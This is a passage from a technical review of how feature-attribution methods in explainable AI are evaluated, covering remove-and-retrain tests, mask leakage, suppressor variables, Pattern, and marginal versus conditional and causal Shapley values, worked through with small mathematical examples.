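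Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative about the target. They ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held up until they began removing the informative features. This result doesn't clearly favor ROAR, because the original model probably did depend on the 12 "uninformative" features. They contain the same noise as the other four, so a linear model can use them to cancel that noise.

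### The retrained model is a different model

That example illustrates a general objection raised by Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, that the retrained model is no longer the one people wanted to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes ROAR as more of an indicator of the key features in the dataset.

Hooker and colleagues anticipated the objection. They argue that the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model if accuracy falls after retraining, and either useless to it or redundant if accuracy doesn't fall. If the pixels were redundant, they expect accuracy to drop suddenly once the last copy of the information is removed, so they test several levels of removal.

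This reply doesn't work for a model that uses only one of two copies. In the earlier example, a correct attribution ranks A first and gives B no importance. After A is removed, a retrained model uses B instead and loses no accuracy. Accuracy drops suddenly only when B is removed too, and a correct attribution gives no reason to remove B early.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) proved in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that an attribution containing no information about the model can score better on ROAR than one that does. Their proof uses two independent coin flips, with the target equal to the first. One model relies on the first flip and another on the second. A correct attribution highlights the flip that each model uses. For the second model, ROAR therefore removes the second flip, and the retrained model still predicts the target perfectly from the first. An attribution that highlights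 the first flip for both models gets the best possible score.

ROAR therefore provides evidence of where a dataset holds information about the target, which may be what someone looking for scientific patterns wants. It is much less useful for finding out whether a particular X-ray model relies on side markers, because a retrained model can learn to use something else.

### Class information in the shape of the mask

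Another problem is that the pattern of removed pixels, called the mask, can itself reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution highlights the object, so ROAR blanks out the side it is on. The retrained network can then get the answer from the position of the blank area, so its accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a bad score.

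They measured this leakage on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They trained a network only on masks, with no pixel values at all. For one method, it reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on full images. In terms of mutual information I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, they split what a retrained network can learn into three parts:

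I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here x′ is the altered image, C is the class and M is the mask. The test should measure only the first term on the right, which is the class information in the image once the mask is known. The second term is the class information in the mask. The third term offsets the second to the extent that the altered image hides the mask. With a fixed fill colour, the mask is easy to recover from the image, so the third term is close to zero and the mask's class information still affects the test result.

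Rong and colleagues therefore made the removed pixels harder to spot. They set each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, and added a little noise. Where removed pixels touch, a system of linear equations gives all their values together. The change made rankings of eight attribution methods much more consistent, as measured by rank correlation:

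| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Neighbour average with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Since retraining now made little difference to the ranking, they dropped the retraining step. The resulting test, remove and debias (ROAD), took 33 seconds for one attribution method, against 3,903 seconds for ROAR. ROAD also avoids the objection about explaining a different model, because it tests the original one. However, *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that ROAD relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, so it works only for images.

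ROAD doesn't remove every effect of the mask's shape. Song and colleagues removed half of each photograph in a collection of bird images in two ways, neither of which used information from a model. After retraining, accuracy was 71 percent when they removed scattered pixels and 28 percent when they removed a single rectangle. A network can partly reconstruct scattered pixels from their surroundings, but not a large hole.

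They then blurred existing attribution maps, which can't add information about the model. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its own method's maps improved their ROAR results. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the winners in the original ranking, seemed to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed more scattered pixels. At least part of the winners' advantage may therefore come from the shape of their masks.

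### Training on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues added a masked copy of every text to the model's training data, keeping a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the words and the same label. This lowered test accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points.

Training with random masks gives removal a definite meaning, because with the usual training objective, the ideal output for a masked text is the probability of each class given the remaining words. Since the masks are random, the model can't learn to predict the class from their shape.

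Training models on masked inputs changed the faithfulness scores considerably. On a dataset of sentence pairs, LIME's sufficiency was 23.8 points better than that of integrated gradients for ordinary models, but only 5.8 points better for models trained on masked inputs. Much of the apparent gap therefore depended on how the models handled unfamiliar inputs. Hase and colleagues suggest that such inputs make it easier to find sets of words that push the model's confidence to an extreme. Hsia and colleagues later showed that people can exploit this.

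The objection about a different model no longer applies if the model trained on masked inputs is also used for the real task. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) takes this approach with the language model RoBERTa and reports no loss of performance on 16 datasets. The approach is convincing for new models, but it doesn't help a hospital that wants to check a model it already uses and can't retrain.

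### Fine-tuning a copy

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) offer a compromise in *F-Fidelity*. They fine-tune a copy of the trained model (train it a little further) on inputs with random parts removed, and use that one copy to test every attribution method. During the test, they remove only a random sample of the highlighted features, and never a larger share of the input than was removed during fine-tuning.

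To check the faithfulness test itself, they mixed increasing amounts of random noise into an attribution, producing six versions. A good faithfulness score should rank these from least to most noisy. In this table, 1 means that removing the most important features first gave the correct order, and −1 means it gave the exact reverse. "Plain removal" uses the original model, and "partial removal" removes random samples of the highlighted features without fine-tuning.

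| Images and attribution method | Plain removal | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Grad-CAM produces smooth, coarse maps. On CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked its versions almost exactly backwards, giving higher scores to the noisier ones. Song and colleagues found the opposite bias, towards smooth maps, so no simple adjustment for the shape of the mask would correct a ROAR score. When Zheng and colleagues removed the least important features first, all four tests gave the correct order in these experiments.

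F-Fidelity was the best of the four, but most of the improvement came from removing less at a time. Fine-tuning made a difference in only one of the four rows. The experiment also assumes that the attribution was good before noise was added. It shows that a score can detect damage to an attribution, which is a useful minimum requirement, but a score could pass even if the undamaged attribution was wrong about the model.

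### Recommendations in 2026

Sridhar and colleagues argue that retraining is often unnecessary. Their method, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and adds a small linear correction to its outputs, fitted so that predictions for masked inputs match those for the originals. They recommend a separate correction for each share of the input removed. On brain scans, this improved the sufficiency of both LIME and SHAP. Some of that improvement follows from the method's design, however, because the correction is fitted to restore the original prediction, and sufficiency measures how well the masked input preserves that prediction. MCal is attractive mainly because it needs only a model's outputs, so it also works for commercial models that users can't retrain.

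In the 2026 version of their paper, Song and colleagues advise against ranking methods by ROAR alone and recommend reporting how smooth each method's maps are. Sarpong and Commey ask authors to state what they compare the input with and what counts as an absent feature.

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) argues that out-of-distribution inputs are sometimes appropriate, for example when testing how a model copes with corrupted images. The altered inputs should match the question, and testers should check separately for impossible ones. In the paper's experiments on census data, preserving the correlations between variables made the altered records more realistic, but the generator still gave substantial probability to negative values for quantities that can't be negative. A tester working with the dialysis records could similarly end up measuring how the model responds to negative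 haemoglobin values.

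## Suppressor variables and what removal scores do with them

Even with perfectly realistic replacement values, a removal test can give importance to a feature that carries no information about the target. Suppose a dataset has two features and a target z, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability:

x₁ = z + noise

x₂ = the same noise

The noise has nothing to do with z, so nobody can predict z from x₂ alone. x₁ carries information about z, but the noise obscures it. With both features, a model can recover z exactly by computing x₁ − x₂. If x₁ is 1.4, for example, z is 1 when x₂ is 0.4 and −1 when x₂ is 2.4. The best model therefore gives the two features equally large weights, 1 and −1, and its predictions get much worse if a tester removes either feature.

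A feature like x₂ is a suppressor variable, meaning that it is independent of the target but helps prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Anthony Conger published a revised definition of the term in 1974. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) used the example above in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* to warn neuroscientists against reading a classifier's weights as a map of the brain. One sensor might record the brain activity of interest mixed with a heartbeat, while another records only the heartbeat. A surgeon who used the weights to decide where to operate could cut into the wrong tissue.

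Haufe and colleagues (2026) give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure varies with age, a model may use age to correct the reading. A model could use lighting or weather in photographs the same way. Suppression might also explain why a low red cell count and high haemoglobin both raised the dialysis patient's predicted risk. The model may have been subtracting one measurement from the other. A first check would be whether haemoglobin alone is associated with death in the hospital's records.

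### The statistical association property

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) proposed that a feature should count as important only if it has a genuine statistical dependency with the target. The 2026 paper by Haufe and colleagues states this as the statistical association property, or SAP. An attribution method has the property if any statistically significant non-zero importance that it gives to a feature xⱼ implies an association between that feature and the target y:

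eⱼ indicates importance ⇒ xⱼ and y are statistically dependent

Because the implication runs in only one direction, it rules out importance for x₂ but doesn't require any for x₁, so a method that scored every feature zero would satisfy it. It also doesn't specify how large the scores should be. Haufe and colleagues therefore describe the SAP as necessary but not sufficient for finding faults, making discoveries and choosing interventions.

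The SAP concerns a feature's relation to the target, whereas faithfulness concerns its relation to the model's output. Whether it is an error to give a suppressor importance therefore depends on whether the attribution should describe the data or the model. Researchers can test the SAP on data they generate themselves, which is a practical advantage.

### The best model when the noise is correlated

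The features in the first example contain identical noise. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a more general case, in which the noise in one feature is only correlated with the noise in the other:

x₁ = z + η₁

x₂ = η₂

Here η₁ and η₂ are normally distributed noise with mean zero, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation c. Both are independent of z, so x₂ is a suppressor whenever c isn't zero.

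The best classifier subtracts some multiple k of x₂ from x₁. This leaves z plus the noise η₁ − kη₂, which has variance

s₁² − 2kc·s₁s₂ + k²s₂²

Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives k = c·s₁/s₂, and the remaining variance is s₁²(1 − c²). The stronger the correlation, positive or negative, the more noise the model can remove. It predicts 1 if x₁ − kx₂ is positive and −1 otherwise. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number changes none of these predictions, so Wilming and colleagues scale the weights until their squares add up to 1:

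w₁ = α and w₂ = −α·c·s₁/s₂, where α = 1/√(1 + (c·s₁/s₂)²)

For c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71. The suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than that of the only informative feature.

The difference can be much greater. In another example from the 2013 paper by Haufe and colleagues, the best classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. In a sample of data, the correlation with the class label was 0.83 for x₁, 0.04 for x₂, and 0.92 for their weighted combination. A user who looked only at the top-ranked feature could therefore mistake a suppressor for a predictor.

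### Pixel flipping and permutation importance

Wilming and colleagues represent pixel flipping by setting a feature's weight to zero. In this model, that is the same as replacing the feature with its average value, which is zero. They measure the damage by the expected squared difference between the target and the model's output f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂:

E[(z − f)²] = 1 − 2w₁ + w₁²(1 + s₁²) + w₂²s₂² + 2w₁w₂c·s₁s₂

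Only the last two terms involve x₂. With the best classifier's weights, the first of them equals α²c²s₁² and the second equals −2α²c²s₁². Together they lower the error by α²c²s₁², so removing x₂ raises it by the same amount:

Pixel-flipping importance of x₂ = α²c²s₁²

Permutation importance shuffles a feature's values among the cases instead of overwriting them with a constant. After shuffling, x₂ has the same variance as before but no correlation with x₁. The term w₂²s₂² therefore stays, and only the last term disappears:

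Permutation importance of x₂ = 2α²c²s₁²

This is twice as large because, after shuffling, the model can no longer cancel the noise in x₁ and also subtracts another case's noise.

With the same numbers as before, the results are:

| Change to the data | Squared error | Importance of the changed feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | – |
| x₂ set to its average | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| x₂ shuffled | 0.74 | 0.51 |
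| x₁ set to its average | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| x₁ shuffled | 2.14 | 1.91 |

Both tests correctly rank x₁ first, but they also give x₂ substantial importance. Removing it more than doubles the error.

These calculations compare the output with the target, while most faithfulness scores compare the model's outputs before and after a removal. For x₂, both comparisons give the same value. Setting x₂ to its average changes the output by w₂x₂, and the average square of this change is w₂²s₂², which again equals α²c²s₁², or 0.25.

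An attribution that satisfies the SAP gives x₂ zero, so it predicts no change when a tester removes x₂. Its infidelity for that removal, adjusted for total contributions, averages the same 0.25. Occlusion gives x₂ an attribution of w₂x₂, which predicts the change exactly, so its infidelity is zero. A method therefore does better on this test if it gives importance to x₂, even though x₂ is independent of the target.

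### Why retraining does not help

Retraining makes altered inputs familiar to the model, but unfamiliar inputs aren't the cause of the problem here. If the remaining noise has standard deviation σ, the best classifier's accuracy is Φ(1/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With the same numbers as before:

| Features available | Standard deviation of remaining noise | Best possible accuracy |
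|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.54 | 96.9% |
| x₁ only | 0.89 | 86.8% |
| x₂ only | No signal to recover | 50% |

Dropping x₂ lowers accuracy by about 10 percentage points, even with perfect retraining. Retraining makes no difference in this example because, when x₂ is fixed at zero, the original classifier uses the sign of x₁, which is already the best rule for x₁ alone. Shuffling x₂ without retraining lowers accuracy further, to 80.9 percent, because it adds noise.

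Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, explain results like these by distinguishing two kinds of association. A feature has an unconditional association with the target if knowing it alone improves the prediction. It has a conditional association if knowing it improves the prediction when the other features are already known. A suppressor has only a conditional association. On its own, x₂ provides no information about z, but once x₁ is known, x₂ helps show how much of x₁ is noise.

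Dropping one feature and retraining on all the others measures conditional association, so it gives importance to x₂. Training a model on one feature alone and comparing it with a model that has no features measures unconditional association. This second test gives x₂ no importance, since a model that uses only x₂ does no better than guessing, and it is the only one of the two suited to checking the SAP.

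Conditional replacement, which chooses a value for x₂ that fits x₁, doesn't solve the problem either, because in this case it still destroys the information in x₂ about the noise. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) shows that, under squared error, conditional replacement measures the same thing as dropping the feature and retraining, apart from a factor of two.

Retraining does help with a different kind of irrelevant feature. Ewald and colleagues generated data with two nearly identical features that were independent of the target. A linear model trained on these data included the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, which has almost no effect because the two parts cancel. Shuffling either feature broke the cancellation and made predictions worse, so permutation importance marked both as relevant. Dropping one of them and retraining correctly gave it no importance. Retraining can therefore separate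 features a model needs from those it doesn't, but suppressors are among the features it needs, as are the 12 "uninformative" features in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data.

### A suppressor ranked above an informative feature

A two-feature example can't show whether a removal test would rank a suppressor above a feature that predicts the target. Suppose we add a weak predictor, x₃ = 0.3z + noise, where the new noise has variance 1 and is independent of everything else. A classifier that uses only x₃ is right 61.8 percent of the time, so x₃ is associated with the target, while x₂ still is not.

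The best model using all three features is 97.0 percent accurate. Setting x₃ to zero lowers accuracy to 96.9 percent, while setting x₂ to zero lowers it to 87.3 percent. Removing one feature at a time therefore makes the suppressor look far more important than the predictor.

The result changes when the tester removes features one after another. Take two rankings that both put x₁ first but disagree about the other two features, and measure the accuracy of the original model without retraining:

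| Ranking | Accuracy with the first two features removed | Accuracy with only the first two features kept |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 61.8% | 96.9% |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 50% | 87.3% |

Both rankings give the same accuracy at every other step. Insertion, where a higher curve is better, favours the ranking that puts the suppressor second, while deletion, where a lower curve is better, favours the one that puts it last. The results differ because x₂ is useful only together with x₁. Once x₁ is gone, x₂ adds only noise, and removing it raises accuracy from 51.4 to 61.8 percent.

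Haufe and colleagues (2026) argue that removing a suppressor always makes classification worse, so methods that give it high importance appear faithful. They say ROAR and ROAD both have this problem. Their argument is correct for removals that leave x₁ in place, but a deletion curve that starts by removing x₁ can penalize a ranking that puts the suppressor too high. The effect of suppressors on a published ranking of methods may therefore depend on the order of removal, much as redundant features made insertion and deletion give different results in the earlier A-B-C example.

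### Which attribution methods give importance to suppressors

Wilming and colleagues worked out what a range of attribution methods give for the two-feature model. Three of the methods need a short introduction:

- A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would alter the model's decision.
- An M-plot, or marginal plot, shows the average output among cases that share a particular value of one feature.
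- FIRM, the feature importance ranking measure, is the standard deviation of that average as the feature varies.

The table applies the formulas to the input (1.5, 0.5), for which the output is 0.70. The numbers mean different things in different rows, so the relevant comparison is whether the last column is zero.

| Method | What it computes here | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | wⱼ | 0.70 | −0.71 |
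| SHAP, features treated as independent | wⱼ × (xⱼ − average of xⱼ) | 1.05 | −0.36 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline x′ = (0, 0) | wⱼ × (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) | 1.05 | −0.36 |
| SHAP, allowing for correlations | Shapley division of the expected output given the known features | 0.75 | −0.06 |
| Counterfactual explanation | Change needed to reach the decision boundary, −f(x) × wⱼ | −0.49 | 0.50 |
| M-plot | Average output given xⱼ | 0.81 | 0 |
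| FIRM | Standard deviation of the average output given xⱼ | 0.68 | 0 |
| Pattern | Covariance of xⱼ with the output | 0.91 | 0 |

LIME behaves like the gradient in this example because its coefficients for a linear model are roughly proportional to the model's weights. The counterfactual explanation changes x₂ slightly more than x₁. Someone who read it as advice might try to change x₂ in the real world, which would have no effect on z.

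M-plots, FIRM and Pattern all give x₂ zero, which Wilming and colleagues attribute to the methods' use of correlations in the training data. The noise left in the best model's output is proportional to η₁ − kη₂. Its covariance with η₂ is c·s₁s₂ − k·s₂², which is zero for k = c·s₁/s₂. The model has removed everything in x₁ that was related to x₂, so its output is statistically independent of x₂, even though x₂ has the larger weight. A method that measures how the output varies with x₂ across real cases will therefore find no relationship.

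The gradient, LIME and integrated gradients instead measure how the model's output changes when x₂ changes and x₁ stays fixed. In the data, the two features usually change together.

However, using the correlations isn't enough, because the version of SHAP that allows for them still gives x₂ some importance. It averages two changes in the expected output. The first is the change from learning x₂ alone, which is always zero. The second is the change from learning x₂ when x₁ is already known, which usually isn't zero. If x₁ is 1.5 and x₂ is exactly at its average of zero, x₂ gets an attribution of 0.12, because its average value suggests that noise isn't the reason x₁ is high. The three successful methods measure each feature's relationship with the output separately, so they don't measure what x₂ adds to x₁.

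### The Pattern formula

Pattern comes from the 2013 paper by Haufe and colleagues, which distinguishes between backward and forward models. A backward model, such as a classifier, estimates the signal from the measurements. Its weights both pick up the signal and cancel the noise, so nobody can tell from a single weight which of the two it does. A forward model describes how the signal appears in each measurement, and its coefficients directly show how strongly the signal appears in each feature.

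To convert a linear classifier into a forward model, write each feature as a multiple of the classifier's output plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the output:

xⱼ = aⱼ·f(x) + εⱼ

Taking the covariance of both sides with f(x) eliminates the remainder:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x)) / Var(f(x))

For a linear model with several outputs, the same argument gives the general formula

A = Σₓ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

where W contains the weights, Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features and Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of the outputs. Haufe and colleagues proved that A is the only forward model that matches a given set of weights in this way. When there is a single output, dividing by its variance changes only the scale, so the table above lists the covariances.

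Haufe and colleagues tested the formula on 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 measurements from an 8 × 8 grid of sensors. They placed a signal in the upper-left and lower-left corners of the grid and a stronger distractor in the upper-left and upper-right corners. They trained logistic regression classifiers and compared the weights and the patterns with the true map of the signal. The weights had an average correlation of 0.44 with the true map. Penalties that shrink the weights raised this to 0.65–0.76, while the patterns reached 0.96–0.99.

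Most of the classifiers' weight maps showed strong activity in the upper-right corner, which contained no signal. This false activity was so consistent across the simulations that it would have passed a significance test. Finding the same important features in repeated analyses therefore doesn't rule out suppressors.

The paper also includes a check on real data. The electrical field of a single source in the brain spreads smoothly over the scalp, so the map of a brain rhythm should look like the field of such a source. Haufe and colleagues extracted five rhythms from a recording of a resting person with 59 electrodes. The field of a single source fit the patterns closely, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.98, but the correlations for the weights were only 0.27 to 0.56. Because the true sources are unknown, this is evidence that the patterns are physically plausible, but not a full test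 of correctness. It is still more informative than a faithfulness score, because the standard of comparison doesn't come from the model.

One weakness of Pattern is that it is reliable only if the model has learned to cancel the noise properly. Suppose a classifier subtracts only half of x₂ from x₁ in the running example. Some of the noise then remains in the output, and Pattern gives x₂ a covariance of 0.26, compared with 1.55 for x₁. Haufe and colleagues warn that poor models produce poor patterns and suggest checking a model's accuracy on new data before interpreting its pattern.

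The other weakness is that Pattern may add little to a much simpler analysis. In the simulations, the covariance between each sensor and the class label recovered the true map about as well as the patterns did, and computing it requires no classifier. For a model fitted by ordinary least squares, the two calculations give the same map up to scale.

### Limits of the two-feature example

Wilming and colleagues present their model as a minimal counterexample, and a single case is enough to refute the claim that a feature with a high removal score must be associated with the target. It can't show how often suppressors occur in practice or how much importance they typically receive. Haufe and colleagues (2026) assert that suppressors are widespread in real datasets, but they support this with plausible illustrations, such as age and blood pressure, rather than a count.

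Exact independence is also a strong assumption. Suppose a little of the signal leaks into the suppressor, so that x₂ = 0.1z + η₂. A classifier that uses x₂ alone is now right 55.6 percent of the time. The best weights are 0.73 and −0.69, close to the earlier ones, and the model still uses x₂ mainly to remove noise. But x₂ is now associated with the target, so the SAP allows it any amount of importance. The negative weight on x₂ also has the wrong sign for someone who wants to know about the data, because x₂ tends to be higher when z is 1. Pattern gives the two features importance in the ratio 1 to 0.1, which matches how much of the signal each one contains. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that the correct importance of x₂ is unclear once there is a leak.

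Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) report in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* that suppressors also receive importance in generalised additive models, which are simple non-linear models that add up a separate curve for each feature and are reputed to be easy to interpret. The paper also extends the idea behind Pattern to these models.

The SAP is harder to apply when features interact. Ewald and colleagues give the example of two independent coin flips and a target that is 1 if exactly one of them is heads. Neither flip is associated with the target on its own, but together they determine it. Read literally, the SAP forbids giving importance to either flip.

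Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, combine this kind of interaction with a suppressor. Their example has two signals, u₁ and u₂, and a distractor d, all independent of each other. The features are x₁ = u₁ + d, x₂ = u₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the target is the sign of u₁ × u₂. The best model removes the distractor from both signals and multiplies the results:

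(x₁ − x₃) × (x₂ + x₃)

The derivative of this product with respect to x₃ is u₁ − u₂, which is almost never zero, so the gradient assigns importance to the suppressor. LIME and a version of SHAP also did so in the paper's simulation. The paper's own method, PatternLocal, starts with a linear approximation of the model near one input, such as LIME's. It then measures how each feature varies with the output of that approximation among similar training cases. In this example it gives x₃ almost no importance, but it needs enough representative training data near each input.

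PatternLocal gives importance to x₁ and x₂, as most people would want, but each of these features on its own is just as independent of the target as x₃ is. The difference is that x₁ and x₂ together provide some information about the target, while x₃ paired with either of them provides none. A criterion that captured this would have to apply to sets of features, and Wilming and colleagues leave the definition of importance in such cases to future work.

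## Correct about the model or correct about the data

Giving importance to a suppressor is a mistake only if an attribution should describe the data. In the two-feature example, the best model gives the suppressor x₂ a weight of −0.71, so changing x₂ alone changes the model's output. A defender of SHAP or the gradient can therefore reply that the model uses x₂ and that an attribution true to the model has to show this. Researchers have argued about this mostly over Shapley values, where the two sides compute different numbers.

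### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

Computing a Shapley value requires deciding what the model outputs when only some features are known. The two common rules fill in the unknown features with many possible values and average the outputs. Under the marginal rule, these values are drawn without regard to the known features, while under the conditional rule they have to fit them, as with the replacements in removal tests.

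Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, compared the rules on the kind of model used earlier, which returns feature A and ignores feature B, an exact copy of A. Suppose both are 1, against an average output of 0.5:

| Known features | Output, marginal rule | Output, conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 |
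| A and B | 1 | 1 |

The marginal rule assigns the whole difference of 0.5 to A and nothing to B. The conditional rule assigns 0.25 to each feature, so B gets half the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal rule is correct. They distinguish a real feature of an object from the number fed into the program. In their view, an attribution should tell us how the output changes when that number changes and the other inputs don't change in response. This requires no knowledge of what causes what in the world, because the inputs cause the program's output. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional rule and used the marginal one as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was already correct, and they wanted to stop others from trying to improve it.

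Their experiments add little to this argument. They used linear models, defined the correct attribution as a feature's weight times its distance from the average, and found that marginal Shapley values came closer to it. But for a linear model, the marginal Shapley value is exactly that product, so their definition almost guaranteed the result.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the application. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value, and replaced up to ten features with their averages in rank order. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much more. This result was again almost guaranteed, because they used a removal test on a model that is linear in the log odds. The better reason to prefer marginal values here is that a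 rejected applicant is asking about the bank's formula.

Their other experiment is stronger evidence because they knew the correct answer in advance. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to give weight to only a few genes in a correlated group. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they also gave credit to genes the lasso had left out. Marginal values worked about as well with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while one step of the conditional calculation took six hours.

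The dispute is still open. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while Sarpong and Commey cite advocates of both versions and ask authors to state which one they compute.

A method can be "true to the data" in this sense without satisfying the SAP. Both rules divide up the model's output, so both give the suppressor in the two-feature example some importance, even though the conditional rule takes account of correlations.

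### Changing an input and changing the world

Haufe and colleagues (2026) question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In one of their examples, x₁ equals the target minus x₂, and x₂ is independent of the target. The best model adds the two features and recovers the target exactly. Editing only x₂ in the model's input changes the output, but when x₂ changes in the world, x₁ changes by the same amount in the opposite direction and the output stays the same.

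The earlier example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not age works similarly. If a clerk types in the wrong age, the patient's predicted risk changes, so Janzing and colleagues are right about that case. Haufe and colleagues are right about a patient who actually gets older, because blood pressure rises as well and a model that corrects properly for age predicts the same risk as before.

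Haufe and colleagues require the SAP because they think people looking for faults, discoveries or treatments need to know about the patient. Their argument is good in the case of treatments, since changing a suppressor like x₂ can't change the target.

The case for the SAP is weaker when the goal is to find faults. *Feature salience* (2026) considers a model that uses a watermark only to remove noise. The paper points out that this isn't shortcut learning, so a high attribution could lead an engineer to the wrong diagnosis, but adds that the watermark may still make the model perform worse. An attribution of zero, as the SAP requires, would hide that problem.

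### The exclusive-or objection

The SAP has a more serious problem with exclusive-or, the earlier case where the target is 1 if exactly one of two coin flips is heads. It rejects both flips, although predicting the target requires both. Removal tests do better, because removing either flip lowers the best possible accuracy from 100 to 50 percent.

Haufe and colleagues' own example of scientific discovery is a disease that depends on a complex interaction between unknown genetic factors, which classical statistics might miss. If the interaction is close to exclusive-or, the SAP rules out the genes that researchers hope to find. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* accepts that suppressors depend on the target once other features are known, but suggests that features that depend on the target only in this way can be of little practical interest. That is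 plausible for a suppressor, but not for two genes that jointly cause a disease.

König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, offer a way to tell some of these cases apart. They start from the predictive power of a set of features, which is the variance of the target that the best model can explain with that set. The gain from adding feature j to all the others then splits into three parts:

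gain from j = power of j alone + interaction − dependence

The interaction is what the unrestricted best model explains beyond the best model that adds a function of feature j to a function of all the other features. The dependence term covers the effects of statistical relationships between the features. It is usually positive, because related features tend to be redundant, but it can be negative, in which case the features predict better together than their separate predictive power would suggest.

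The whole gain from a flip in exclusive-or comes from interaction, while the whole gain from the suppressor in x₁ − x₂ comes from a negative dependence term. A criterion that accepted features only if they had predictive power on their own or took part in an interaction would therefore keep the flips and reject this suppressor.

It would also reject some real causes. In one of König and colleagues' examples, a student gets 4 exam points for doing the homework and 2 for attending a review session, but students who did the homework tend to skip the session. Attendees and non-attendees both average 3 points, so attendance has no predictive power alone, and its gain of 0.75 again comes entirely from dependence. The SAP allows attendance to be important only because the possible scores differ, with 2 or 6 points for attendees and 0 or 4 for the others. If both features were normally distributed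 with the same correlation, attendance would be fully independent of the points, and the SAP would rule out any importance for it. The criterion can also accept features that are not causes. In the example from Gjølbye and colleagues, the suppressor enters the best model through a product, so it too would count as part of an interaction.

The decomposition is still useful on real data. In a study of 6,496 wines, König and colleagues found that residual sugar was among the features whose removal most hurt predictions of quality, mainly because of its relationship with density. Sugar and density rise together but have opposite effects on quality, so each masks the other's effect. Citric acid looked irrelevant when they removed it, even though it was one of the best predictors alone, because its information largely overlapped with that of volatile acidity.

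### What cc-Shapley adds

The suppressor and the review session look alike in this decomposition, and the difference between them is causal. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, build causal knowledge into the Shapley value. In their main example, a doctor measures blood glucose to find out whether a patient has diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. They simulate patients with the formula

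glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 for 15 percent of patients and 0 for the rest. The carbohydrates average 60 grams and have no effect on diabetes, so they are a suppressor.

Glucose is a collider, a variable that two others both influence. Learning the value of a collider creates an association between its causes. If glucose is high after a large breakfast, the breakfast may explain it, so diabetes becomes less likely. This effect, called collider bias, leads ordinary Shapley values to give a large breakfast a negative attribution, as if it protected against diabetes.

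To avoid this, cc-Shapley treats the feature under study differently from the features that form its context. For feature xⱼ and context S, it measures

E[Y | xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

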